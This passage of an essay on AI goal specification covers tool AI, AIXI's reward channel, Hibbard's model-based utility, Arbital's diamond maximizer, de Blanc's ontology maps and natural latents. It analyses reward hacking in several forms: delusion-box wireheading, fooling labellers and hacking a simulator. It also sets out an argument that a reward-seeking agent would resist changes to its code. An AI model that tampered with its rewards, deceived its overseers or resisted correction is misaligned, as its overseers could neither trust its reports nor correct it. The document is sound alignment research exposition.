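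Karnofsky also says that no utility function drives a tool, although the pseudocode from the year before has a line that builds one. Both can be right if he means that the program doesn't choose its own behaviour to maximize utility. The loop ranks actions by their predicted outcomes, but the program doesn't choose how to word its report by predicting what the reader will do next. Karnofsky infers that a tool may misunderstand a question but has no reason to trick anyone. private_messaging similarly says that an Oracle that gives out tea recipes should not extensively optimize what it says to get tea made.

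Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool might do something dangerous to gather data that would help it score its options. He replied that a tool works from the data it already has. If more data would help, it can report this and give instructions for collecting them, and people can decide whether to go ahead. He was willing to let a tool collect some data by itself, through a short list of simple actions known to be safe, and to extend the list as experience showed that people did not need to review particular steps.

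When Karnofsky asked which function in the pseudocode was supposed to be dangerous, Tallinn picked `predict`. In a later email he wrote that the pseudocode hid all the potential problems in that function, since a function that predicts everything better than people do would itself be a general AI. Karnofsky saw it as a calculation like any other. He argued that people can imagine the consequences of an action without performing it, and that a computer could do the same with a formula that takes data and a possible action and produces a prediction.

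Tallinn's objection is a good one against the program Karnofsky had in mind, in which `predict` does what the human mind does on much better hardware, with more data than any person could process. Nobody could check such a function by reading it. The tumour model's `predict` is one line of arithmetic, which anyone who remembers logarithms can check in a few minutes. Karnofsky's `interpret` would need human-level skill at understanding what a speaker wants, whereas the 2014 procedure avoids natural language by having people write $U$ themselves. The two proposals have the same loop, but the limited model makes the 2014 version much easier to defend. It also makes that version much less useful, since it can only answer questions about what someone put into the model.

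A limited model also removes an ambiguity that a commenter on Karnofsky's critique noticed. `predict` could estimate what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program outputs that action. The two estimates can differ a lot. A program that predicts the effects of its own output might give a high score to an absurd plan because reading it would shock people into doing something else. The tumour model avoids this ambiguity because its input is a schedule of doses and it has no variable for the screen or the person reading it.

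Karnofsky considered a tool the natural default for advanced AI, because practically all software up to then could run as one. Programmers have since built many systems that carry out tasks on their own, so that part of his case is now weaker. But what programmers usually build doesn't determine whether they can separate the scoring from the execution. Tallinn pointed out that somebody could undo the separation by adding a main loop that repeatedly gets the best action from the tool and carries it out. Karnofsky thought this would probably be easy. Yudkowsky later disputed how safe the tool would be even without the loop.

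### Small computers

Another argument in the 2014 comment is that anyone who builds a practical system will have to limit the model anyway, because a computer's power is usually "a microscopic fraction" of what it is used to predict.

Simulating the tumour atom by atom for 90 days is far beyond any existing computer. A billion cells weigh about a gram and contain roughly $10^{23}$ atoms. Programs that simulate individual molecules advance in steps of about a femtosecond, and 90 days contain $7.8 \times 10^{21}$ femtoseconds. Even if each atom took only one operation per step, a machine performing $10^{18}$ operations a second, about as fast as the largest supercomputers, would need $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ years, nearly two billion times the age of the universe. This calculation leaves out the rest of the patient. Emmy, the agent in *Embedded Agency*, has the same problem on a larger scale because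 she has to model the whole world.

private_messaging applies this to the search as well. A simple formal definition can tell a program to go through every possible answer and pick the best, but no real machine can do that, so engineers have to cut the search down. To do so they need ways of formalizing "restricted solutions and restricted ontologies", meaning fewer candidate answers and fewer kinds of thing for those answers to be about. The tumour program could search $10^{95}$ plans only because its model has so little in it. On this view, an AI that searches every possible action for its effect on the entire world exists mainly in definitions, and the systems people actually build will be narrower because they have to run.

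This is a strong argument that models will be limited, but it doesn't show that they will be fixed or that people will be able to read them. A small model can still be updated, and a robot that keeps correcting a crude map of a room will usually do better than one that doesn't. Engineers can fit a model onto a computer by choosing a few variables with clear meanings, or by letting a learning algorithm compress the data into millions of numbers that no one can interpret. Both models are tiny compared with the world, but only the first makes it easy to write $U$.

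### What people still have to do

Under this position, people make many of the decisions, starting with which model to use. Whoever built the tumour model decided to treat all the cells as identical and toxicity as a running total that never goes down. The search can't test either assumption, because both are built into every plan it considers.

Writing $U$ also takes judgement. The goal "below one cell" can be met while many patients still have tumour cells. If the figure of 0.93 cells is an average over many patients whose tumour cells die independently of one another, about 61 percent of those patients would still have at least one tumour cell after 90 days. Lowering that to 1 percent would take 110 days at the full dose, which breaks the toxicity limit. The program can do this arithmetic for any threshold, but somebody has to decide how much toxicity a better chance of a cure is worth,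 and the patient will probably have an opinion on that.

Then people have to judge the plan. They can do this a bit at a time, as Karnofsky's users do when they ask for a different road. If a patient can't face treatment on Sundays, that could be added as a constraint, and the search would return a plan that starts on a Monday and takes 104 days instead of 90. A plan is harder to judge when its flaw is something nobody thought to forbid. Earlier in the thread, private_messaging had warned that a program asked to fold proteins might get its high scores by hacking the simulator, and that people use AI because they don't want to think through all the possible solutions themselves. A person who checks every plan thoroughly gives up some of that convenience.

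Karnofsky called a powerful version of the tool "enormously dangerous", even if it left the decision to people, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about somebody using it to take control of the world than about the program acting on its own. The tumour program is too limited to be used that way, but its user still has to know what it leaves out. A doctor looking at the 90-day plan sees a cell count and a toxicity total, and would have to ask the patient about everything else.

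## The case for goals about the world outside the model

The patient on the 90-day plan wants to be rid of a tumour, and the owner of the kitchen machine wants a hot drink. Neither wants a number in a computer's memory. People who favour goals about the physical world can therefore accept that a doctor gets useful plans from a small model, but they hold that the goal itself concerns the state of the patient or the kitchen. They also expect any capable system to revise its model as it learns, so a goal written for one model will eventually have to work with another.

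Some revisions are easy to handle. Suppose new scans show that the tumour contains both drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells, and the engineers replace the variable $N$ with $N_s$ and $N_r$. The old utility function no longer has its input, but people can easily see that the new goal should be $N_s + N_r < 1$ because they know what $N$ represented. A machine would have to make the same repair without that knowledge, perhaps in a model that nobody can read. A summary on LessWrong describes the task as designing preferences that keep an agent optimizing the same external facts as it changes its representation of them.

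### AIXI's reward channel

A goal defined over sense data would never need this repair, because a camera sends the same kind of image whatever the machine concludes about physics. Peter de Blanc points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) that the set of possible input sequences is one part of an agent's ontology that does not change, and that AIXI takes advantage of this.

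In the version of AIXI's formula that *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives, the value of a possible future is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k$$

where $t$ is the current step, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ (between 0 and 1), $m$ is the last step of the agent's life and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When AIXI averages this sum over possible environments, an environment loses half its weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains in what sense this is optimal: another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none gets a higher expected reward under this weighting. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it isn't computable.

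AIXI uses its observations to make predictions, but the sum it maximizes includes only rewards. An owner who presses a reward button whenever tea arrives has therefore given the machine a goal about the button's signal. LessWrong's *Delusion Box* credits Yudkowsky with an early form of the worry that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

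Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), made this worry precise with a hypothetical device they call the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. Each of the agent's actions includes an ordinary action and a small program $d$. The box runs $d$ on each observation $o$ from the world, so the agent receives $d(o)$ instead of $o$. At first $d$ leaves $o$ unchanged, but an agent that seeks reward can change $d$ to report a reward of 1 at every step.

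Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since it pays 1 whenever it is there. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even if honest work would pay the full 1 in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

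If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box. If the average is 0.9, it switches by the time it is about 91 percent sure. Exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent eventually abandons any honest work that yields less than the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One has a goal defined over its observations and can feed itself the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal. Another gets a point for each correct prediction and can replace the world with something very predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself. (This is little help to an owner who wants tea.)

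An agent that feeds itself rewards isn't necessarily harmless either. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's code, and argue that in a simplified case the best reward-seeking agent behaves just like an agent that only tries to survive. The box supplies the maximum reward as long as the agent is there to program it, so the only remaining threat to that reward is somebody changing the agent's code. They present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not theorems with proofs, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident about the box. But the argument for the reward-seeker is so short that it is hard to see where it could go wrong if those assumptions hold.

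One could keep AIXI and replace the reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to utility functions over the whole interaction history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed. This is an improvement for the kitchen machine because a history in which the arm tapes a photograph over the lens differs from one in which it brews tea, even if both end with the same image. But somebody still has to write a function that judges from a long list of arm movements and images whether the machine made tea.

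### Hibbard's formula

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposed that a machine judge outcomes using its own model of the world. He starts from the idea that people already do something similar. For example, he cares whether his dogs are happy, and when he can't see or hear them, he judges how they are doing from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen.

The agent first learns a model. Given a history $h$ of actions and observations, it picks the program $q_0$ that best combines being short with making $h$ probable. The program has internal states that the agent doesn't observe, and $z$ stands for one possible history of those states. The utility of $h$ is then

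$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

For the kitchen machine, let $u_{q_0}$ be 1 if $z$ ends with tea in the cup and 0 otherwise. After the machine has brewed tea and looked at the cup, the probability of tea given $h$ might be 95 percent, so $u(h) = 0.95$. If the machine tapes up a photograph instead, $h$ includes the taping. The model predicts that the camera will show a cup of tea whatever is in the cup, so the image is no evidence of tea. If the probability of tea was 5 percent before, it stays the same, and $u(h) = 0.05$.

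Hibbard works through two tiny worlds in which the agent can fake its own observations. In one of them, a hidden switch is on or off. It keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random new one. The agent sees the switch on a screen, but it can also make the screen show whatever it likes. It scores a point at each step if its previous action matches the switch. By watching, it can be right on three steps out of four and guess on the fourth, for an average of $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it controls the screen, it can't see the switch and its average drops to 0.5. It therefore leaves the screen alone. An agent that scored points for matching the screen would do the opposite:

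| What the action has to match | Average if the agent watches | Average if the agent controls the screen |
|---|---|---|
| The switch | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The screen | 0.875 | 1 |

In the other world, the relevant variable never appears on a screen and the agent has to infer it, but faking the observations again lowers its score. Encouragingly, the reason is general. An agent scored on a hidden variable usually does better when it knows more about that variable, and false observations destroy that information. Hibbard notes an exception for an agent that has learned an accurate model of a fully predictable world, since it has no further reason to look. He also acknowledges that two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid faking their observations.

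The formula leaves open how the designers write the utility function $u_{q_0}$, which they have to supply at the start, before $q_0$ exists. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, a description that the agent will later match against its learned model. In the switch world, the specification is "the environment variable that is observed". If the goal is that John Smith is healthy, the specification might be his name and address with some photographs. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching exist but doesn't describe them. A specification may match nothing in the model, or several things. If it matches nothing, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later.

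So the formula removes a reason to fake the evidence, but somebody still has to find $c$. That now means sorting the states of a model that nobody has seen, rather than arrangements of matter, into tea and everything else. Hibbard's utility function also takes model states as input, as the fixed-model procedure does, so it is about the world only to the extent that the model keeps learning and gets things right. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he gives the example of a man who mistakes the pistol on his table for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

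### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky's diamond thought experiment focuses on the part that Hibbard left to an unnamed algorithm. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains problems in AI alignment, asks for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. Diamond is only an example, chosen because the amount of it seems to have an exact definition, which is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition doesn't depend on reservoirs or on what anyone meant to drink.

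Two separate things can still go wrong. The programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, which Arbital calls an unknown substrate. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to find diamonds inside the agent's model, which is an unknown representation. A chemist in 1900 who programs every part of a model by hand has the substrate problem, since she can find the carbon atoms in her model but doesn't know about protons. A modern chemist has the representation problem when a learning algorithm produces a model made of a billion unlabelled numbers.

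AIXI has the representation problem in an extreme form. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs and, as with Solomonoff induction, only their predictions have a known meaning. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that predicts well because it simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and tries to guess AIXI's next observation. To count diamonds with this program, a utility function would have to find the civilization in the simulation, decode how it thinks, and locate its concept of diamond, if it has one. Even then, the method would work only if the civilization had estimated how much diamond there is in AIXI's surroundings.

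The programmers could avoid this by fixing the representation in advance. Arbital's AIXI-atomic considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have described them before they knew about nuclei. Each atom in a simulated universe has a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the atoms of type 6 whose list contains exactly four atoms, all of type 6. A computer can evaluate this function on any future the agent considers. Arbital also simply gives the agent a rule for working out what its webcam would show in each universe. The goal is now a function of complete physical states, which nobody could write for tea.

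But AIXI-atomic would run in the actual universe, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. The agent couldn't conclude from the evidence that its physics was wrong, because every hypothesis it can consider has the same physics. The simplest remaining explanation would be an enormous computer, itself built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then choose its actions for their effect on the amount of diamond in the supposed universe around that computer. It would assign no value to the diamonds its programmers can hold, because it would treat them as part of the simulation. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do next, and such a prediction seems hard to make.

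Unlike an agent that uses the delusion box, AIXI-atomic has a goal about external matter and doesn't try to fool itself. It fails because the matter it is trying to rearrange doesn't exist.

It wouldn't be enough to add the right physics to the list of hypotheses. Suppose the engineers let the agent believe in universes of quarks but leave the utility function alone, so that it returns some constant $k$ for any universe without basic carbon atoms. If $p$ is the probability of a classical universe and $D$ is the diamond count there, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

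$$p\;\mathbb{E}[D \mid a] + (1-p)\,k$$

The second term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. An agent that is 99.999 percent sure it lives among quarks will still choose its actions based entirely on the 0.001 percent chance that it doesn't. Arbital similarly says that giving quark universes zero probability and giving them constant utility produce identical behaviour.

A sensible agent would instead decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and count those. Arbital calls this utility rebinding, which means carrying a goal over from an old model to a new one with different basic parts, and reports that there isn't even a candidate formula for it. Even here the agent has to make a choice. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons. If the agent's old model had only one kind of carbon,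 its old goal doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person when we already know which parts of a human mind chimpanzees have.

Arbital gives two answers to the objection that programmers could start from current physics, since physicists now know about quarks. One is that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may lie beneath them. I would put more weight on the other answer.

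A realistic agent would model an airplane in terms of wings for some purposes and atoms for others. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics. A goal about diamonds would then have to be linked to the new representation, even though the theory of matter had stayed the same.

### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc had already tried to write down a procedure for this, at least for small models. His agent starts with a model $O_0$ that its programmers understand, with a utility function $U$ over its states. Then it comes to believe that another model, $O_1$, is more accurate. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each state of $O_1$ to states of $O_0$, and uses it to define the new utility function:

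$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U(\phi(s)), \quad\text{or}\quad U_{\text{new}} = U \circ \phi$$

This has the same form as $u(c(x))$ for the three-molecule cup, but $c$ had to start from physical matter. $\phi$ connects two models that are both in the computer's memory, so a program can search for it. If $\phi$ is uncertain, it maps each new state to several old ones with weights that add up to 1, and the new state's utility is the weighted average of the old states' utilities.

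To choose among possible maps, de Blanc asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Take a state of $O_1$, translate it into $O_0$, let $O_0$ predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what $O_1$ predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the tables of probabilities with which action $x$ leads from each state to the next in the two models, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the tables of sensor readings for each state. De Blanc writes $\phi^{-1}$ for the translation from old to new, although it need not be an exact inverse. The conditions are

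$$\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi \approx T_1^x, \quad \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1} \approx T_0^x, \quad A_0\phi \approx A_1, \quad A_1\phi^{-1} \approx A_0$$

He measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The program looks for the $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ that make the total as small as possible. (The total printed in the paper has an extra factor in each sensor term that doesn't fit the sizes of the tables, but the accompanying text gives the conditions above.)

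De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U$ is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best result was this map:

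| New cell | Weights on the old cells | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old cell 1: 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Old cell 2: 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Old cell 2: 0.503, old cell 3: 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | Old cell 3: 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Old cell 4: 1 | 1 |

The agent should go to the new right end, as most people would expect. The program found from the two models' behavior that cell 5 was the new version of cell 4, without being told.

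It is less clear that the program found what the owner wanted. In the four-cell corridor, the right end is also the cell three steps from the left end. In the five-cell corridor, the right end is cell 5, but the cell three steps from the left end is cell 4. The result is good for an owner who wanted the agent by the right-hand wall, but not for one who wanted it next to a kettle three steps from the door. Both owners had the same old utility function, so no method that uses only that function and the two models can distinguish them. De Blanc mentions cell 4 as an answer one could defend by "stretching plausibility a bit".

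De Blanc acknowledges the method's other limits. It is ad hoc and works only for models that have a finite list of states and share the same actions and sensors. It also becomes impractical for large models. The corridor needs a table of 20 weights for $\phi$, but a model with 40 yes-or-no variables has about $10^{12}$ states, and a map between two such models would need about $10^{24}$ weights. The method also relies on the two models being similar. De Blanc expects them to be similar because both describe the same reality, and people who look for latent variables shared between models have tried to justify this assumption.

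*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a more recent definition that uses lists of features instead of lists of states. A linear ontology translation is a linear map $\Psi$ that converts the features of one ontology into those of another. It must satisfy $\Psi \circ \hat\lambda = \lambda$, where $\hat\lambda$ and $\lambda$ are the functions that describe the same events in the first and second ontologies. This could be far more compact than a table with a row for every state. But someone who can't yet describe events in both ontologies can't check whether a map meets the condition.

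### Cancer since 1950

Medicine has gone through changes of this kind, in which the useful variables changed without any new physics. In 1950, pathologists usually diagnosed cancer by checking under a microscope whether cells looked abnormal and had invaded the surrounding tissue. In 1960, Peter Nowell and David Hungerford reported an unusually small chromosome in patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Over the following decades, biologists came to explain cancers by mutations in the genes that control how cells grow and divide.

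What counts as cancer has also changed. In 2000, the World Health Organization published a third edition of its classification of tumours for cancer registries. It reclassified polycythaemia vera, an overproduction of red blood cells, from uncertain to malignant, and borderline ovarian tumours from malignant to uncertain. If a machine's goal had been to minimize the number of registered cancers, its score would have changed without anybody getting better or worse.

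Rebinding the 1950 goal to the genetic model isn't simple either. Healthy people carry many cells with cancer-causing mutations, and most never become tumours, so "no cells with cancer-causing mutations" doesn't match the old goal. De Blanc's criterion is hard to apply to a growth that looks like cancer under the microscope but never spreads, because the sensor readings match the old state "cancer" while the later course of the disease matches the old state "benign". In 2016, an international group of pathologists took the word "carcinoma" out of the name of a growth like this, a type of thyroid tumour that stays inside its capsule, partly to spare patients unnecessary treatment.

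This history supports the view that the goal was always about patients' health rather than the 1950 model. Patients then and now want to avoid dying of the disease or suffering from it, and doctors revised the category partly to serve that purpose better. The revision also depended heavily on people who knew the purpose. The pathologists weighed the risk of missing a dangerous tumour against the harm of unnecessary surgery, and they could not have derived that judgment from the old definition or the genetic data.

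### Is the problem an artifact of hand-coding?

A commenter on the Arbital article thinks the whole difficulty is "an artifact of the toy example". Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write out a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter considers this an obvious dead end for real goals, and almost as obvious a one for diamonds. The serious proposals work indirectly, by defining what the system should do in terms of its perceptions and letting it learn what words refer to. Whatever process first taught the system what a programmer is can teach it again under a new theory of physics. More likely, its beliefs about programmers will adjust along with its other beliefs.

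Six months later, the commenter still thought this was a serious concern and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised it. According to the same comment, people at MIRI fell back on a subtler justification when pressed, but the commenter knew of no public account of it.

The objection is right about AIXI-atomic, which fails because its programmers allowed it only one kind of physics and tied its goal to a token in a fixed format. Hardly anyone would now build a system that way. As Wyeth and Hutter note, developers train frontier AI systems mainly to predict the next token of text, and a system trained like this acquires many concepts that nobody wrote down. People also kept wanting diamonds after physicists discovered the proton.

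But learning from perceptions brings back a problem that the diamond example was meant to avoid. Suppose a system learns "diamond" from photographs that people have labelled. The labels fit the hypothesis that the word means diamond, but they also fit the hypothesis that it means whatever convinces the labellers, including good cubic zirconia. The difference hardly matters while the system is only sorting photographs, but it matters a great deal if the system chooses actions to get more "diamond", because the easiest way to satisfy the second meaning may be to fool the labellers. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that developers still use reinforcement learning, and so still use reward signals. The commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but objects to describing or attacking it in terms of diamonds and physics.

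Arbital suggests some approaches that don't depend on hand-coding every object. One is to restrict the agent to models with an explicit causal structure, so that a program can look for the cause of a picture of a diamond. Hibbard's two small worlds had such models. A program could also search the model for anything that fits a description, such as things with bonds to four others of the same kind, and repeat the search whenever the model changes. If several candidates fit, the agent would ask its programmers instead of averaging over the candidates. It then needs a reliable way to identify its programmers, which is another case of the same problem, though the commenter would say that the agent can learn this too.

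The article also concedes that people may avoid the problem in practice. If they can read the changes to a system's model as quickly as the system makes them, or if the changes leave the important levels intact, they can do the rebinding themselves, as the engineers did with $N_s$ and $N_r$. The owner of the tea machine could then give it a goal about the kitchen without a general theory of rebinding, for as long as somebody can still find the cup in the model.

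## The case that different models share the same concepts

People can keep finding the cup in a machine's model only if the model contains something that corresponds to a cup. Some researchers expect that it usually will, because a system that predicts kitchens well has reason to track cups and tea, however it models quarks. A goal about tea could then attach to the coarse concept and carry over when the model changes, without anyone having to define tea as a function of microstates or freeze the model. This works only if good models share the concept of tea.

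### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Most of what people care about is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that a model infers rather than observes directly. Eyes receive light, and the brain infers trees, cars and other people's moods from it. When someone wants a friend to be happy, the input to that preference is a variable in the person's own model of the world. It can't be the complete physical state of the world, because people had preferences long before they knew about quantum fields.

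Yet the person wants the friend to actually be happy, not just to believe that the friend is happy. Wentworth might want someone who went missing ten years ago to live a happy life, even though he may never find out whether they do. This creates a problem when a variable in a person's model corresponds to nothing outside it. A person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, no arrangement of matter would satisfy that wish, and it isn't clear what a machine built to help should do.

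Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and saying what "correspond" means. De Blanc's translation method was for an agent that changes its own model. Here one model belongs to a person and the other to a machine, which can't inspect the person's model. If the machine plans with the person's model, it repeats the person's mistakes, but if it plans with its own, that model may lack the variables that the person's utility function takes as input.

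Asking people what they want can mislead an AI about what they value. Suppose it shows people pictures of possible futures and asks for a ranking. One future includes a genocide in a country that gets little news coverage, and hardly any of the pictures show it. People rank it level with an otherwise identical future without the genocide, and the AI may conclude that they object only to mass graves that appear in the news. To rank the AI's actions instead, people would have to predict the results themselves, and Wentworth notes that an action such as genetic engineering might not even fit into a premodern person's model. Watching how people behave reveals nothing about their concern for strangers whom their choices never affect.

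He is more hopeful about ordinary objects. Trees grow in many places, and anyone who examines one learns something about the others. An alien with a very different model could notice this regularity too, because it is useful for prediction, much like Dennett's real patterns.

### Natural latents and a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalized this idea in *Natural Latents*. They consider two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two spoonfuls from the same cup. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural over them if it meets two conditions. One is mediation, which means that once you know $\Lambda$, seeing $X_1$ doesn't help you predict $X_2$ any better.

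$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The other is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Roughly, mediation requires $\Lambda$ to include everything that the two parts have in common, and redundancy requires it to include nothing else.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure failures of mediation, as de Blanc did for his maps. For failures of redundancy they use the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing only $X_i$. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

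Take a coin whose chance of landing heads, its bias $p$, is unknown. Flip it 10,000 times on Monday and 10,000 times on Tuesday. For someone who knows $p$ exactly, Monday's flips are no help in predicting Tuesday's, so mediation holds. The share of heads on either day estimates $p$ with a standard error (the typical size of the mistake) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{10{,}000}} \le \frac{0.5}{100} = 0.005$$

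If 10,000 flips each day give 7,020 heads on Monday and 6,960 on Tuesday, the estimates of the coin's bias are 0.702 and 0.696. Either day's flips alone give nearly the same estimate, so redundancy nearly holds. With only one flip each day, the bias would still satisfy mediation, but redundancy would fail because a single flip is too little to estimate the bias closely.

Even 10,000 flips can't determine every decimal place of the bias, and rounding the bias discards information that the two days share. If the bias is 0.7, both days will almost always give 0.7 to one decimal place. But someone who knows only that the bias is between 0.65 and 0.75 can still learn about Tuesday's flips from Monday's, because 7,400 heads on Monday make about 7,400 on Tuesday likely. If every bias in that range is equally likely, Monday's flips provide about two bits of information about Tuesday's. Rounding to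 two decimal places reduces this remaining information, but if the bias is 0.7, both days then give 0.70 only about half the time.

| Candidate for $\Lambda$ | Are the days independent given $\Lambda$? | Does each day alone fix $\Lambda$? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | Yes | To within about 0.005 |
| The bias to one decimal place | No | Yes, unless it is close to a rounding boundary |
| Whether Monday had more heads than tails | No | Yes, unless the coin is nearly fair |
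| The full list of Monday's flips | Yes | Only Monday does |

### Why the other model must contain the concept

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model with its own latent variable. They divide what they observe into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and assign the same probability to every combination of their values. Each latent also satisfies mediation, meaning that it fully explains why the two parts are related. The models can differ in every other way. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

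The "if" part has a short proof in the exact case. Given any value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Both are ways of calculating Alice's latent, and by redundancy they always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. (If each were 0 half the time and 1 half the time, they would disagree half the time.) So each value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

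The "only if" part holds because Bob could use the full list of Monday's flips as his latent. This list satisfies mediation trivially, since someone who already knows Monday's flips learns nothing more about Tuesday by seeing them again. He could also use the list of Tuesday's flips. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it has to be a function of Monday's flips alone and also of Tuesday's flips alone, which is the redundancy condition.

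The result still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{med}$ bits and redundancy by $\epsilon_{red}$, the uncertainty about the redundant variable given the mediating one is at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for two batches of 1,000 coin flips, where every bias is equally likely at first and the redundant variable is whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, which makes the bound about 0.12 bits. With 10,000 flips in each batch, the uncertainty falls to about 0.018 bits and the bound to 0.037. The two batches then have different majorities only about once in 180 experiments, nearly always because the coin is close to fair.

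De Blanc had simply expected two models of the same reality to be similar enough to translate between, and the theorem gives conditions under which a translation must exist. It doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. If Bob's latent is the list of Monday's flips, he can estimate the bias by counting heads. If his latent is the position of every molecule in the kitchen, whether there is tea in the cup may also be a function of it, but nobody can write that function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

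Many pairs of variables have no natural latent, but Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect minds to use one when it exists. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so it suits a system with little room to store what it needs for prediction. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, and a system that must cope with missing or faulty inputs will tend to rely on information that many inputs repeat.

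### Does tea qualify?

If someone takes two spoonfuls from a well-stirred cup, either is enough to measure the liquid's temperature and how much caffeine is in it. Once they know the temperature and the full composition, the positions of the molecules in one spoonful don't help predict the positions in the other. So any good model of the cup should determine the liquid's temperature and composition, whether or not it has separate variables for them. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example of a container of gas that has settled down, where the temperature is approximately natural over well-separated portions of the gas.

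The word "tea" is vaguer. Suppose Alice calls a liquid tea if it contains more than a certain amount of leaf compounds. Either spoonful is enough to tell whether the liquid is tea, unless the amount is very close to her limit, so redundancy holds and Bob's latent must determine the answer. The same would be true of any other limit, so although Bob's model can express Alice's, he has no reason to use it rather than a slightly different one. Her yes-or-no variable also fails mediation, because both spoonfuls have the same strength and the variable doesn't specify it.

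The history of the liquid is harder to account for. Chomsky's brewed cup and his cup from the tea-filled reservoir can have the same contents, so you can't tell from a spoonful which cup it came from. Redundancy therefore fails, and Alice has no guarantee that Bob's latent distinguishes the two cups. Some of the history can be recovered if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are instead samples from the taps of two houses in the town. Either sample shows whether the water supply has tea in it, so a good model of the town's water should include that fact.

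There is also a general concept of tea, like Wentworth's concept of a tree. Two people who each study a thousand randomly chosen cups will describe tea in nearly the same way, as brown, usually hot, somewhat bitter and made from leaves. This description is a better candidate for a natural latent than the label on any single cup. It should be enough for a machine that makes ordinary tea for an ordinary owner, though not for deciding whether chamomile counts as tea.

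### Do trained models agree?

Wentworth and Lorell also give everyday evidence that concepts are shared. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already narrowed down what it might refer to. Researchers have found many interpretable features inside neural networks, which is encouraging, but people who look for recognizable features will tend to find those and miss the others.

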